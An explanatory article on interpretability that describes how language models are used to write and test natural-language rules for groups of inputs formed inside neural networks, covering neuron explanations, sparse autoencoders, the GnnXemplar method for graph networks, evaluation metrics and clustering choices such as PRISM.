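# Using language models to write rules for the groups of inputs a neural network forms internally

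## What is being described, and what counts as a rule?

A neural network processes an input (a sentence, a picture, a user in a social network) by turning it into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. If two inputs produce nearly the same numbers at some layer, later layers will usually process them in nearly the same way. Training therefore produces groups of inputs that the network represents similarly, but nobody chose those groups or wrote down what their members share. To find out what they share, researchers can show a large language model some inputs from inside a group and some from outside it, and ask for a property that only the inputs inside the group have. They want the answer to be a *rule*, which is a statement in words that is true or false of any given input.

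Three models take part. The *target model* is the network whose groups need explaining. The *explainer* is a language model that reads the examples and writes the rule. The *judge* is a language model that decides whether the rule applies to each input it is given, without seeing inside the target model. In a typical judging task, described in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), GPT-4o gets an explanation of one unit in a language model and 25 text snippets, ten that activate the unit most strongly and fifteen random ones, and returns a one or a zero for each. The same language model can be both explainer and judge. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to having language models write explanations and then grade them with little human checking.

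The practice comes from two papers. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 samples from two sets of texts and searched for a statement more often true of one set than of the other. They already listed the inputs that trigger a neuron, one of a network's individual units, as a set worth describing. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each explanation by how well a language model could predict the neuron's activity from it. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons with a score of 0.8 or more out of 1, but they still treat the work as the seminal one. Later researchers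 applied its procedure to other units.

### Activations, neurons and features

Each number that the network computes internally for an input is an *activation*. The list of activations that represents the input at one layer is its *embedding*. An embedding can be treated as a point in space, so we can measure the distance between two embeddings. The most direct way to form a group is to take inputs whose embeddings lie close together. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), for instance, groups the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, when their embeddings are neighbours and the target model assigns them the same class.

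A single activation can define a group too. In a language model, a *neuron* is one of the intermediate values in a feed-forward layer, which transforms each piece of text separately after another part of the network has mixed in the context. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero, so every neuron splits all possible inputs into two sets. The cutoff at zero is a convention, but it matters because a neuron may respond weakly to one kind of text and strongly to another. An explainer that reads only the inputs with the highest activations may therefore describe only a small, coherent subset of the inputs above zero.

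Neurons have a worse problem. Many are *polysemantic*, which means that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input, and then no single short rule fits. The usual account of this is *superposition*: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons instead of a neuron to itself. On that account the better unit is a *feature*, a direction in the space of activations, and researchers look for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes an embedding $x$ and computes

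$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and at the same time pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry of $f$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$ (Kim and colleagues give 16,384 to 262,144 entries as the typical range), yet for any one input usually fewer than 1% of the entries differ from zero.

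A feature's group is the set of inputs that switch it on. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and so tracks mathematics, and another that fires on "freind" and "recieve", and so tracks misspellings. A person can work out what either feature tracks in a few seconds but cannot do this for a hundred thousand features, and studies that relied on human readers typically stopped at around a hundred.

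### From examples to a rule

Suppose an electricity company uses a network to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine, and one neuron in it behaves as follows.

| Positive examples (the neuron fires) | Negative examples (the neuron stays at zero) |
|---|---|
| No power in our house since six this morning. | Thanks, the power came back at noon. |
| The whole building is dark again. | Will there be an outage on Sunday? |
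| Our freezer has been off since last night! | A cable is hanging over the pavement and sparking. |
| The lights just went out and my father is on oxygen. | Please resend my March bill. |
| Nothing in the flat works, not even the doorbell. | How do I change my address? |

The explainer reads both columns and proposes the description *the writer has no electricity at the time of writing*. This is true of all five messages on the left and none on the right. It counts as a rule because anyone can apply it to an eleventh message and get a yes or a no.

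A topic label such as "power cuts" does not separate the group from other messages, because the question about Sunday and the thank-you note are both about power cuts but lie outside the group. A list of important words such as "power, lights, outage" does worse, because it catches the same two negatives and also misses the dark building, the freezer and the flat where nothing works. Printing the five positive messages as a gallery introduces no error, but readers must guess what the messages have in common, and they may guess differently.

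Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Induction*, found the same gap in real data. For a collection of potentially misogynistic social media posts, a standard topic model returned word lists such as "women, power, female". Their own system returned concepts, each with a test they call an inclusion criterion, such as "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?" A language model can apply the criterion to every post in the collection, including posts that weren't used to write it. Lam and colleagues also keep a few representative posts next to each criterion, which is sensible because examples show a reader how to interpret the words.

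Researchers differ in how strictly they hold a rule to its wording. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read an explanation $E$ as the claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the inputs that $E$ describes: for every input $q$ in a test set, the activation $a(q)$ is above zero exactly when $q$ belongs to the set that $E$ picks out. Zhong and colleagues had used a looser standard. Their statements compare two texts, so "is military-related" only has to fit the text from one set better than the text from the other.

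The strict reading makes a rule much easier to refute, which is the point of having one, but ordinary language is sometimes ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, and they remark that explanations often need explanations of their own. The electricity rule is similarly ambiguous, because a writer whose kitchen sockets are dead but whose lights still work could be said either to have electricity or to lack it.

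Ten messages also don't determine a single rule. *Something in the writer's building has stopped working* fits both columns just as well, and the two candidate rules give different results only on a new message, such as a complaint about a jammed front door. A test therefore needs *held-out examples*, which are inputs the explainer was not given.

### Group, prediction or truth

Testing a rule also requires deciding what it should agree with. Three facts about each message to the electricity company can easily disagree: whether the neuron fires, whether the network marks the message urgent, and whether an experienced dispatcher would consider it urgent. The sparking cable message leaves the neuron at zero, but the network may well mark it urgent through some other route, and would be right to do so. The freezer message makes the neuron fire and the network may mark it urgent, although a dispatcher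 would let it wait behind the man on oxygen. The same rule can therefore match the group perfectly, the network's predictions fairly well and real urgency rather badly.

*Fidelity* is agreement with the target model rather than with the true label. The term is still ambiguous, because the target model supplies both the group and the prediction, and a rule could be compared with either. Armgaan and colleagues draw the explainer's positive examples from a group of neighbouring nodes, but they measure fidelity by joining all the rules for a class with "or" and comparing the result with the class that the model predicts. High fidelity by this measure is good evidence that the rules jointly match the model's predictions, but only weak evidence that each rule fits its own group.

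A rule that accurately describes a model's predictions can look wrong when compared with the true labels. One dataset in *GNNXEMPLAR* is a graph of users labelled active or inactive. The inactive users connect mainly to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class described users surrounded by other inactive users. The explanations for this dataset still agreed with the model's predictions at a rate of 0.92. Armgaan and colleagues then plotted the neighbourhoods of inactive users with the model's predictions in place of the true labels, and found that the model had classified the neighbours as inactive too. This check is informal because it relies on a plot rather than a count, but it is plausible that the rule described the model correctly even though it was wrong about the users. Anyone trying to repair the model would want to know about this error.

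Group membership also differs from prediction because a rule for a group describes which inputs belong to it, but not what the network does with them afterwards. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word takes a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, but "fires on full stops" is the correct rule in either case.

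### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the electricity company wants the rule to match group membership. It collects a hundred new messages, fifty that activate the neuron and fifty that don't, and gives them to the judge with the rule. Each verdict falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the message activates the neuron and whether the judge says it fits the rule.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
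|---|---|---|
| Judge: the rule applies | 45 true positives (TP) | 15 false positives (FP) |
| Judge: the rule does not apply | 5 false negatives (FN) | 35 true negatives (TN) |

*Precision* is the share of inputs covered by the rule that really belong to the group, and *recall* is the share of the group that the rule covers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{45}{60} = 0.75, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90$$

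Low precision is the mark of a rule that is too broad, low recall of one that is too narrow. Work on neuron descriptions also uses the names purity and coverage for the same two qualities. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{90}{110} \approx 0.82$$

F1 ignores the true negatives altogether. *Balanced accuracy* includes them. It averages the share of insiders that the rule gets right and the share of outsiders that it gets right:

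$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right) = \frac{0.90+0.70}{2} = 0.80$$

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would also be 0.80 here, but only because the two columns are the same size. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020) point out in *The MCC-F1 curve* that if 90% of the inputs are negative, a classifier that always answers no has an accuracy of 0.9. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than random guessing.

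Balanced accuracy can also mislead, especially for features that are active on under 1% of inputs. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that the average of the per-class recalls, which for two classes is balanced accuracy, stays the same however common or rare each class is, while precision changes with the mix. Suppose that messages that fire the neuron make up 1% of the company's real mail, and that the fifty outsiders in the test were typical of the rest. Among 10,000 messages, the rule then covers 90 of the 100 insiders and 2,970 of the 9,900 outsiders. Balanced accuracy is still 0.80, but precision falls from 0.75 on the test's even split to 0.03, or thirty-three wrong messages for every right one, and F1 falls to about 0.06. Cao and colleagues give a milder example with 10 true positives, 30 false positives, 60 true negatives and no false negatives,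 where balanced accuracy is 0.83 and precision is 0.25.

One way around the problem is to gather inputs that satisfy the rule and count how many activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the work by Bills and colleagues, which placed them among the best-explained 0.6%. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 supply words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, so even these explanations missed, on average, half of what activated their neurons. For example, the neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on a sentence about a Wednesday music class but not on "Thursday", and it also activated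 on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Precision could differ on the text GPT-2 XL was trained on, since a language model wrote the test sentences.

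## How does one system get from embeddings to a written rule?

Armgaan and colleagues presented GnnXemplar as a talk at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It explains *graph neural networks*, which work on items joined by links, such as papers and their citations. Each item, or *node*, starts with a list of attributes, for example the words in a paper's abstract. At every layer the network recomputes each node's list from the node's own values and those of its neighbours. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, write this step as

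$$h_v^{l+1} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_v^{l},\ \mathrm{AGG}(\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_v^{l}, h_u^{l}) : u \text{ linked to } v\})\big)$$

where $h_v^{l}$ is the list for node $v$ at layer $l$. MSG turns each neighbour's list into a message, AGG pools the messages (often by averaging) and UPD combines the pool with the node's own list. After two layers an embedding depends on everything within two links of the node, and after three layers on everything within three. In *node classification* the network turns each final embedding into a class for that node, such as a paper's topic.

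Earlier explainers for these networks mostly searched for a small pattern of nodes and links that recurs within a class. That suits molecules, which often share the same chemical groups. But in a citation graph with 1,433 attributes per paper, hardly any two neighbourhoods are identical, and a single neighbourhood can contain thousands of papers. Armgaan and colleagues therefore look for repetition among the embeddings.

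### Choosing the exemplars

GnnXemplar represents each region of the embedding space by one node, called an *exemplar*. Armgaan and colleagues took the idea from a psychological theory that people classify a new thing by comparing it with remembered examples. A good exemplar should be typical of many nodes, which they measure by counting the other nodes that have it as a near neighbour.

For a training node $v$, the set $k\text{-NN}(v)$ contains the $k$ training nodes with the closest embeddings among those that the network puts in the same class. The *reverse k-nearest neighbours* of $v$ are the nodes that have $v$ in their own sets. The *representative power* of $v$ is the share of its predicted class that these reverse neighbours make up:

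$$\Pi(v) = \frac{|\{u : v \in k\text{-NN}(u)\}|}{|\{u : u \text{ has the same predicted class as } v\}|}$$

Suppose a network gives six papers the same class, each embedding is a single number, and $k = 2$. No paper counts as its own neighbour.

| Paper | Embedding | Two nearest neighbours | Reverse neighbours | Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | B, C | 2/6 |
| B | 2 | A, C | A, C, D | 3/6 |
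| C | 4 | A, B | A, B, D | 3/6 |
| D | 9 | B, C | E, F | 2/6 |
| E | 18 | D, F | F | 1/6 |
| F | 20 | D, E | E | 1/6 |

The relation is one-way, so an exemplar's group can differ from the set of nodes closest to it. For example, D represents E and F, although neither is among D's two nearest neighbours. C is not in D's group, even though it is much closer to D than E is.

One exemplar rarely covers a class, so GnnXemplar chooses a set of exemplars whose reverse neighbours together include as many training nodes as possible. It builds the set greedily, at each step adding the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered. In the example, B and C tie for the highest score. If GnnXemplar chooses B first, it covers A, C and D. C would then add only B, while D would add E and F, so it chooses D next, and the pair covers five of the six papers. Choosing the two nodes with the highest scores,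 B and C, would have covered four.

Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph, but the greedy set always covers at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the number of nodes that the best set covers. To see why, consider the gap between the number of nodes covered by the best set of $b$ exemplars and the number covered by the greedy set so far. Adding all $b$ of the best exemplars to the greedy set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close at least $1/b$ of it, and the greedy step does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/b$ of the previous gap. After $b$ steps, at most $(1-1/b)^b$ of the original gap remains, which is always below $1/e$. The argument needs coverage to be *submodular*, meaning that a node never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it.

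The guarantee matters less in practice because Armgaan and colleagues added exemplars until they covered at least 95% of the nodes, instead of fixing $b$ in their experiments. The coverage of such a set is at most 5 percentage points below that of the best set of the same size. This argument doesn't limit the number of exemplars, and each extra one adds another rule for someone to read.

Other ways of choosing exemplars would give quite different groups. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) start with the node nearest the class average and repeatedly add the node farthest from those already chosen. (They credit GnnXemplar with this method, but Armgaan and colleagues describe the coverage method above.) In the example, this method would pick D and then F, which together cover only E and F. It spreads exemplars out reasonably well but favours outliers.

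An earlier method, BONSAI, used reverse-neighbour coverage to shrink training graphs, and *HERALD* (2026) reports that BONSAI is biased towards *homophilous* graphs, in which linked nodes usually share a class. BONSAI compares the raw structure of neighbourhoods before anyone trains a network, so the bias may not carry over to trained embeddings. It does not appear in GnnXemplar's results, where fidelity ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on four *heterophilous* graphs, in which linked nodes often differ in class, and from 0.78 to 0.92 on four homophilous ones.

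Comparing every pair of nodes is slow, so Armgaan and colleagues also compute neighbours for a random sample only. They prove that a sample of $z \geq \ln(2/\delta)(2+\theta)/\theta^2$ nodes estimates any node's representative power to within $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 3,000 nodes, however large the graph. But their experiments use $k = 5$, so a node has five reverse neighbours on average, and in a class of 1,000 training nodes its power averages 0.005, a tenth of that error. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, selection took 690 seconds with every node and as little as 0.7 seconds with a sample, and fidelity levelled off at 0.75 to 0.78 by the time the sample contained 5 to 10% of the nodes.

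### Writing the rule as code

The explainer then writes a rule for each exemplar, which Armgaan and colleagues call a *signature*. They randomly draw fifty positive examples from the exemplar's reverse neighbours and fifty negative examples from outside that set. They use thirty of each for writing the rule and twenty of each for validation.

The explainer, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gets a summary of each node rather than the neighbourhood itself, so the prompt stays the same length however many links a node has. The summary contains the node's attributes, the share of each predicted class among nodes one link away, two links away and so on, and the average distance of those nodes from the exemplar on each attribute.

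The explainer writes a Python function that takes such a summary and returns true or false. The loop runs as follows:

1. The starting function is trivial. It may, for instance, return true for every node, which is right for all the positives and wrong for all the negatives.
2. GnnXemplar runs the current function and collects the nodes that it gets wrong.
3. The explainer reads the function and those nodes, and names the single most important change to make. It doesn't write new code yet.
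4. In a new prompt, the explainer gets the history of attempts and the advice, and writes a revised function.
5. The loop stops when accuracy on the validation nodes reaches 95%, or after five rounds.
6. The explainer translates the function into English.

Because the system writes the rule as code first, no judge has to interpret it. The program gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a hundred thousand nodes. When an explainer had to write the rule in one attempt, without the loop, fidelity was lower and more variable on every graph.

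The advice in the loop isn't always good. There is an example in the prompts that Armgaan and colleagues print for Questions, the graph of active and inactive users of the question-and-answer site Yandex Q. The exemplar is an inactive user, node 11757. An early function returned true if a user's third attribute was above 3.0 and at least half of the user's neighbours were inactive. It rejected every negative but accepted only 46% of the positives. The explainer then received details of two users whom the function had wrongly rejected. Their third attributes were 0.61 and 0.59, so the threshold of 3.0 was clearly the obstacle. Instead of lowering it, the explainer advised raising the threshold for inactive neighbours from half to 70%, on the grounds that the function was too lenient.

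A stricter condition can't make the function accept a user it has already rejected. The advice probably did no lasting harm, because the final English rule still has the threshold at 50% and the loop scores each new version. Armgaan and colleagues tried only Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, as the explainer. A stronger model might make fewer such mistakes.

### From signatures to a rule for a class

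The signatures for one class, joined by "or", form the rule for the whole class:

$$f_c(v) = \sigma_{1}(v) \lor \sigma_{2}(v) \lor \dots \lor \sigma_{m}(v)$$

where each $\sigma$ is the signature of one exemplar. A node belongs to the class, according to the rule, if at least one signature is true of it. Adding a signature can therefore raise recall but never lower it. It can also let in more outsiders. If each of ten signatures wrongly accepts 1% of outsiders, the combined rule may accept as many as 10%.

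For the citation graph TAGCora, the rule for the class "Rule Learning" joins two signatures. The first gives a paper 0.5 points if its text contains "ILP", "meta-knowledge" or "hypothesis space". It adds 0.3 if over 80% of the directly linked papers are in Rule Learning, and 0.2 if over 80% of the papers two links away are. The signature is true at 0.5 points or more, so a paper needs either one keyword or to pass both link tests. The second signature has the same form, but uses the keywords "logic program", "inductive logic programming" and "ilp" and lower thresholds of 70% and 50%.

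The neighbours' classes in these conditions are the network's own predictions, so to apply the rule to a new paper, you first have to run the network on the papers around it. The rule can explain a paper's class by its neighbours' predicted classes, but it doesn't explain those predictions. Using the network's predictions in the rule may also inflate the fidelity scores. On a homophilous graph, a rule that copied the majority prediction among a node's neighbours would probably agree with the network quite often, and Armgaan and colleagues don't report how often.

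### What the negative examples teach

Armgaan and colleagues define a signature as a formula that, for nodes in the exemplar's group, is true exactly when the network assigns the exemplar's class. But every node in the group has that class by construction, so a function that always returns true satisfies the definition, and only negative examples can make the rule informative.

The rule requested in the prompt must be true for the group and false for nodes outside it, which is stricter than the definition. Many nodes outside the group may have the same predicted class as the exemplar. In the six-paper example, C would count as a negative for D. If the explainer wrote a rule that covered C, D, E and F, the loop would mark C as a mistake and prompt the explainer to narrow the rule, although the rule for the class should cover C.

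How often a random negative shares the exemplar's class depends on the class sizes. With forty classes of equal size, only about one random negative in forty would do so, and the contrast would mostly show what separates the exemplar's class from the others. In Questions, most users are active, so most random negatives for an active exemplar are active too, and the contrast should show what separates one set of active users from the rest. For an inactive exemplar such as node 11757, nearly all the negatives are active. In the printed prompt, both positives have only inactive neighbours and both negatives have only active ones, so the neighbours alone are enough to tell them apart.

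The same procedure can thus produce a description of a class or of one region within it, and readers can't always tell which from the wording. The final English rule for active users is that their neighbours are mostly active too. This would be true of nearly any region of active users, so the rule has lost any local detail learned from the contrast.

Someone who wants a rule for the class could draw negatives only from other classes. To find what unites the group, they could instead keep same-class negatives, perhaps choosing those most similar to the positives, and score each signature on group membership. Armgaan and colleagues train on membership but score only the combined rule for the class.

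### How well the rules matched the network

The experiments cover eight graphs. The table gives the network's accuracy on the true labels, then the fidelity, precision and recall of GnnXemplar's rules against the network's predictions, and the fidelity of the best baseline.

| Graph | Nodes and classes | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Precision | Recall | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
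| TAGCora | papers, 7 topics | 74% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer | papers, 6 topics | 66% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| WikiCS | articles, 10 topics | 78% | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 | no result |
| ogbn-arxiv | papers, 40 subjects | 63% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 | no result |
| Amazon-ratings | products, 5 ratings | 46% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Questions | users, 2 classes | 97% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | no result |
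| Minesweeper | board cells, 2 classes | 80% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes | synthetic nodes, 4 roles | 96% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

GnnXemplar outperformed all three baselines in every comparison, but the baselines were weak. They were designed to explain classifiers of whole small graphs, and Armgaan and colleagues adapted them by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and treating it as a separate graph. The baselines often ran out of memory, produced no formula, or produced a pattern that nobody could match against continuous attributes. A decision tree trained on the same node summaries that GnnXemplar uses would have been a more informative comparison.

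Rules can also be extracted without a language model. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, extract them from a simplified graph network in which each class score is a weighted sum of the words in a node's neighbourhood. For every node, they remove one word occurrence at a time and leave it out if no combination of the removed words could change the predicted class. The remaining words form a minimal set that guarantees the prediction. They then train decision trees on which words appear in these sets and how far those words are from the node, and read the rules off the branches. The rules reached up to 30.2% higher fidelity than those of LogicXGNN, an earlier system that also learns its rules with decision trees. Cavalcante and Rocha don't compare their rules with GnnXemplar's, and the guarantee holds only for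 the simplified network. It is still unclear how much of GnnXemplar's fidelity depends on using a language model.

The fidelity figures themselves need some care. With forty classes, even a rule that always says no would match the network about 97% of the time if each class were tested against all the others in their natural proportions. The reported 0.84 for ogbn-arxiv makes more sense if half of the test nodes came from inside the class and half from outside. On such a split, recall $r$ and precision $p$ imply that the rule wrongly accepts a share $q$ of outsiders, and they also fix the fidelity:

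$$q = \frac{r(1-p)}{p}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{r + (1-q)}{2}$$

For ogbn-arxiv this gives $q \approx 0.007$ and a fidelity of 0.83. The same calculation comes within 0.02 of the reported fidelity on seven of the eight graphs and within about 0.03 on the eighth, Questions. A baseline that scored 1.00 on recall and 0.50 on precision for Citeseer supports the same conclusion. Citeseer has six classes, so a rule that accepts everything would average a precision of about 0.17 on the natural mix.

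If the test sets were evenly split between insiders and outsiders, precision would be lower in actual use, for the same reason that the electricity company's rule did so badly on real mail. TAGCora's rules would wrongly accept about 14% of outsiders. With seven classes of equal size, outsiders are six times as common as insiders, so precision would drop from 0.85 to about 0.49. These numbers are rough because they are based on averages over classes, but users of the rules should expect a drop of roughly this size.

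On WikiCS, the rules miss 42% of the test nodes that the network puts in the class, even though the exemplars were supposed to cover at least 95% of the training nodes. Exemplars that cover a class well in the embedding space evidently don't guarantee rules that cover it well. The explainer may have fitted its thresholds and keywords too closely to the few positives it read. Same-class negatives are a less likely cause of the low recall, since WikiCS has ten classes and most random negatives will come from the other nine.

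### Which settings matter

Choosing exemplars at random instead of by coverage lowered fidelity. Fidelity also depended on neighbourhood size. On WikiCS it rose from 0.72 at $k = 1$ to 0.78 at $k = 5$, then fell to 0.69 at $k = 100$. On Questions it fell from 0.92 at $k = 5$ to 0.86 at $k = 100$. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the fall to the less typical nodes that large neighbourhoods bring in.

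They also varied the number of positive and negative nodes used in each round of feedback. Twenty of each worked best on both graphs. With 1 or 5 of each, the feedback covered too few kinds of mistake, and with 100 or 200, the explainer had trouble identifying what mattered. On TAGCora, fidelity ranged from 77% to 83% across three network designs.

GnnXemplar reports no test that directly varies the number of exemplars. It also doesn't report the cost of the language model, which must grow with the number of exemplars because each one can take five rounds of two requests. The paper does acknowledge a more fundamental limitation, which is that the method has access only to the embeddings and so can't show how the network produces them from attributes and links. A keyword in a signature may be common in the group without influencing the prediction.

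Sahoo and Mishra address this gap by measuring how strongly each attribute affects a class score. To test their method, they planted an artificial attribute that agreed with one class for 95% of nodes, retrained the network, and checked where the attribute ranked for that class. It ranked first in nine of eleven trials and second or third in the other two. Armgaan and colleagues did not run a comparable test on GnnXemplar.

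### Whether the English matches the code

All the scores above are for the Python functions. Armgaan and colleagues don't score the English sentences, and their survey of sixty people measured whether readers preferred text to diagrams, not whether the text was accurate.

The English rule for Rule Learning does differ from its code. In the English version, a paper can qualify by using the phrase "hypothesis space", "meta-knowledge" or "inductive logic programming". It can also qualify through its neighbours at one and two links, if "a large majority" of them are in the class. Consider three papers that mention none of these phrases:

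| Paper | Code | English |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions "logic programming" without "inductive" | true | false, unless its neighbours qualify |
| Shortens "integer linear programming" to "ILP" | true | false, unless its neighbours qualify |
| 75% of direct neighbours and 55% of those two links away are in the class | true | depends on what counts as a large majority |

Other rules lost more in translation. The rule for another TAGCora class, "Probabilistic Methods", requires that "at least 20–80%" of a paper's neighbours belong to the class, which doesn't set a threshold. For inactive users in Questions, the English rule requires a profile "closely matching" that of node 11757. The code could compare numbers, but the profile's attributes are mostly averages of word vectors, and the explainer had no ordinary words for the individual numbers. A reader without node 11757's profile can't apply the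 rule.

The translation works better when the conditions are easy to put into words. In BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with small house-shaped patterns attached, a node is the tip of a house if it links to exactly two "middle" nodes and nothing else. Anyone can check this condition if they know the classes of the node's neighbours.

Geng and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same problem in GraphTrail, an earlier explainer by Armgaan and others. GraphTrail builds formulas from abstract concepts and then illustrates each concept with a small graph. On a set of molecules, its formulas reached 66% fidelity, but none of the graphs it displayed was a chemically valid molecule. Geng and colleagues therefore computed fidelity on the explanations that users see.

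GnnXemplar could be checked the same way. A judge would see only the English rule and summaries of some held-out nodes, and its verdicts could be compared with the outputs of the code and the network. Disagreement between the judge and the code would reveal a bad translation, and disagreement between the code and the network would suggest a bad rule.

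## How are groups of examples found inside a model?

GnnXemplar builds its groups around exemplars. Researchers who study language models mostly cluster whole embeddings or collect the inputs that activate a single neuron or feature, and they may then split those inputs into several groups. All of these methods depend on settings that the researcher chooses, such as the number of clusters or a cutoff. These settings affect which examples the explainer receives, so a poor choice can lead to a bad rule.

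### Clustering embeddings

The most common method is *k-means*, which divides embeddings into $k$ clusters. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. For the six papers A to F, with embeddings 0, 2, 4, 9, 18 and 20, the best division into two clusters puts A, B, C and D together and E and F together. With three clusters, D is on its own. GnnXemplar, by contrast, made D the representative of E and F.

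If $k$ is too small, one cluster contains several kinds of input, and the explainer has to write either a list or a rule vague enough to cover them all. If $k$ is too large, inputs of one kind are split across clusters and appear among both the positive and negative examples. The explainer then looks for a difference that may not matter to the target model, and the rule is too narrow.

*Hierarchical clustering* avoids fixing a single number of clusters, $k$. It builds a tree by repeatedly splitting or merging clusters, and the researcher chooses where to cut the tree, which determines how broad each group is. Cutting a tree of customer messages near the top might give a group with the rule "complaints", while cutting lower down might give "complaints about power cuts at night". But if an early split separates inputs that belong together, no later split can reunite them.

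Both methods normally place every input in some cluster, including inputs that resemble nothing else. *Density-based clustering* leaves such inputs out and keeps only regions where many embeddings lie close together. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 100,000 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, at every layer of several models, and required at least 50 tokens per cluster. The median share of tokens that fell into any cluster was only 45%, and the share declined from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. With k-means, the remaining tokens would have joined the nearest cluster and could have been among its positive examples. Leaving them out should make the rules cleaner, but it also leaves more than half of the tokens without a rule.

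The kinds of clusters found also depend on the layer. Specht and colleagues had a language model label clusters from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Purely grammatical clusters were common through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's, and clusters that mixed grammar with meaning became more common after that. The same text can therefore lead to rules about prepositions at one layer and rules about subject matter at another.

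### Where to cut off one feature's activations

For a single neuron or feature, the group consists of the inputs that activate it above a chosen cutoff. A low cutoff includes many weakly activating inputs, which may have little in common, while a high one can exclude a second kind of input that the neuron or feature also responds to.

Suppose another neuron in the electricity company's network activates on reports of power cuts and, less strongly, on meter readings.

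| Activation | Message |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | No power in the shop since noon. |
| 9.0 | Our whole street is dark. |
| 8.6 | The electricity went off an hour ago. |
| 8.1 | Half the village has lost power. |
| 4.2 | My meter shows 48213. |
| 3.9 | Reading for May: 10577. |
| 3.5 | The dial says 00932, is that right? |

An explainer that reads only the four messages with the strongest activations will write something like *the writer reports a power cut*. This rule is true of four of the seven messages, so its recall is 0.57. If the held-out examples also come from the strongest activations, measured recall will be 1.00 and nobody will notice that the rule misses the meter readings.

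If the explainer reads all seven messages in one list, it may write a rule that is too broad, such as *the message is about the customer's electricity*, which also covers questions about bills and planned outages. Two separate lists would make it much easier to write two precise rules and join them with "or".

Choosing positive examples at random from all inputs with activation above zero may not help either, if one meaning is much more common. If 95% of the activating messages are about power cuts and the rest are about meter readings, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no meter readings. Sampling from different levels of activation is safer, but it only works if the meanings produce activations of different strengths.

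### PRISM: several descriptions for one feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) automates the making of the separate lists. PRISM runs a large collection of text excerpts, each up to 512 tokens long, through the target model and averages the neuron's activation over each excerpt. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these averages. A separate sentence encoder turns each excerpt into an embedding that represents its meaning, and k-means divides the excerpts into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the twenty excerpts in each cluster that activate the neuron most, with the most active tokens in brackets, and describes what they share.

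To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and Kopf and colleagues compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score, called *AUC*, is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the neuron more strongly than a random text does. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They tested 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL with different numbers of clusters:

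| Clusters per neuron | Average score of the descriptions | Score of the best description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

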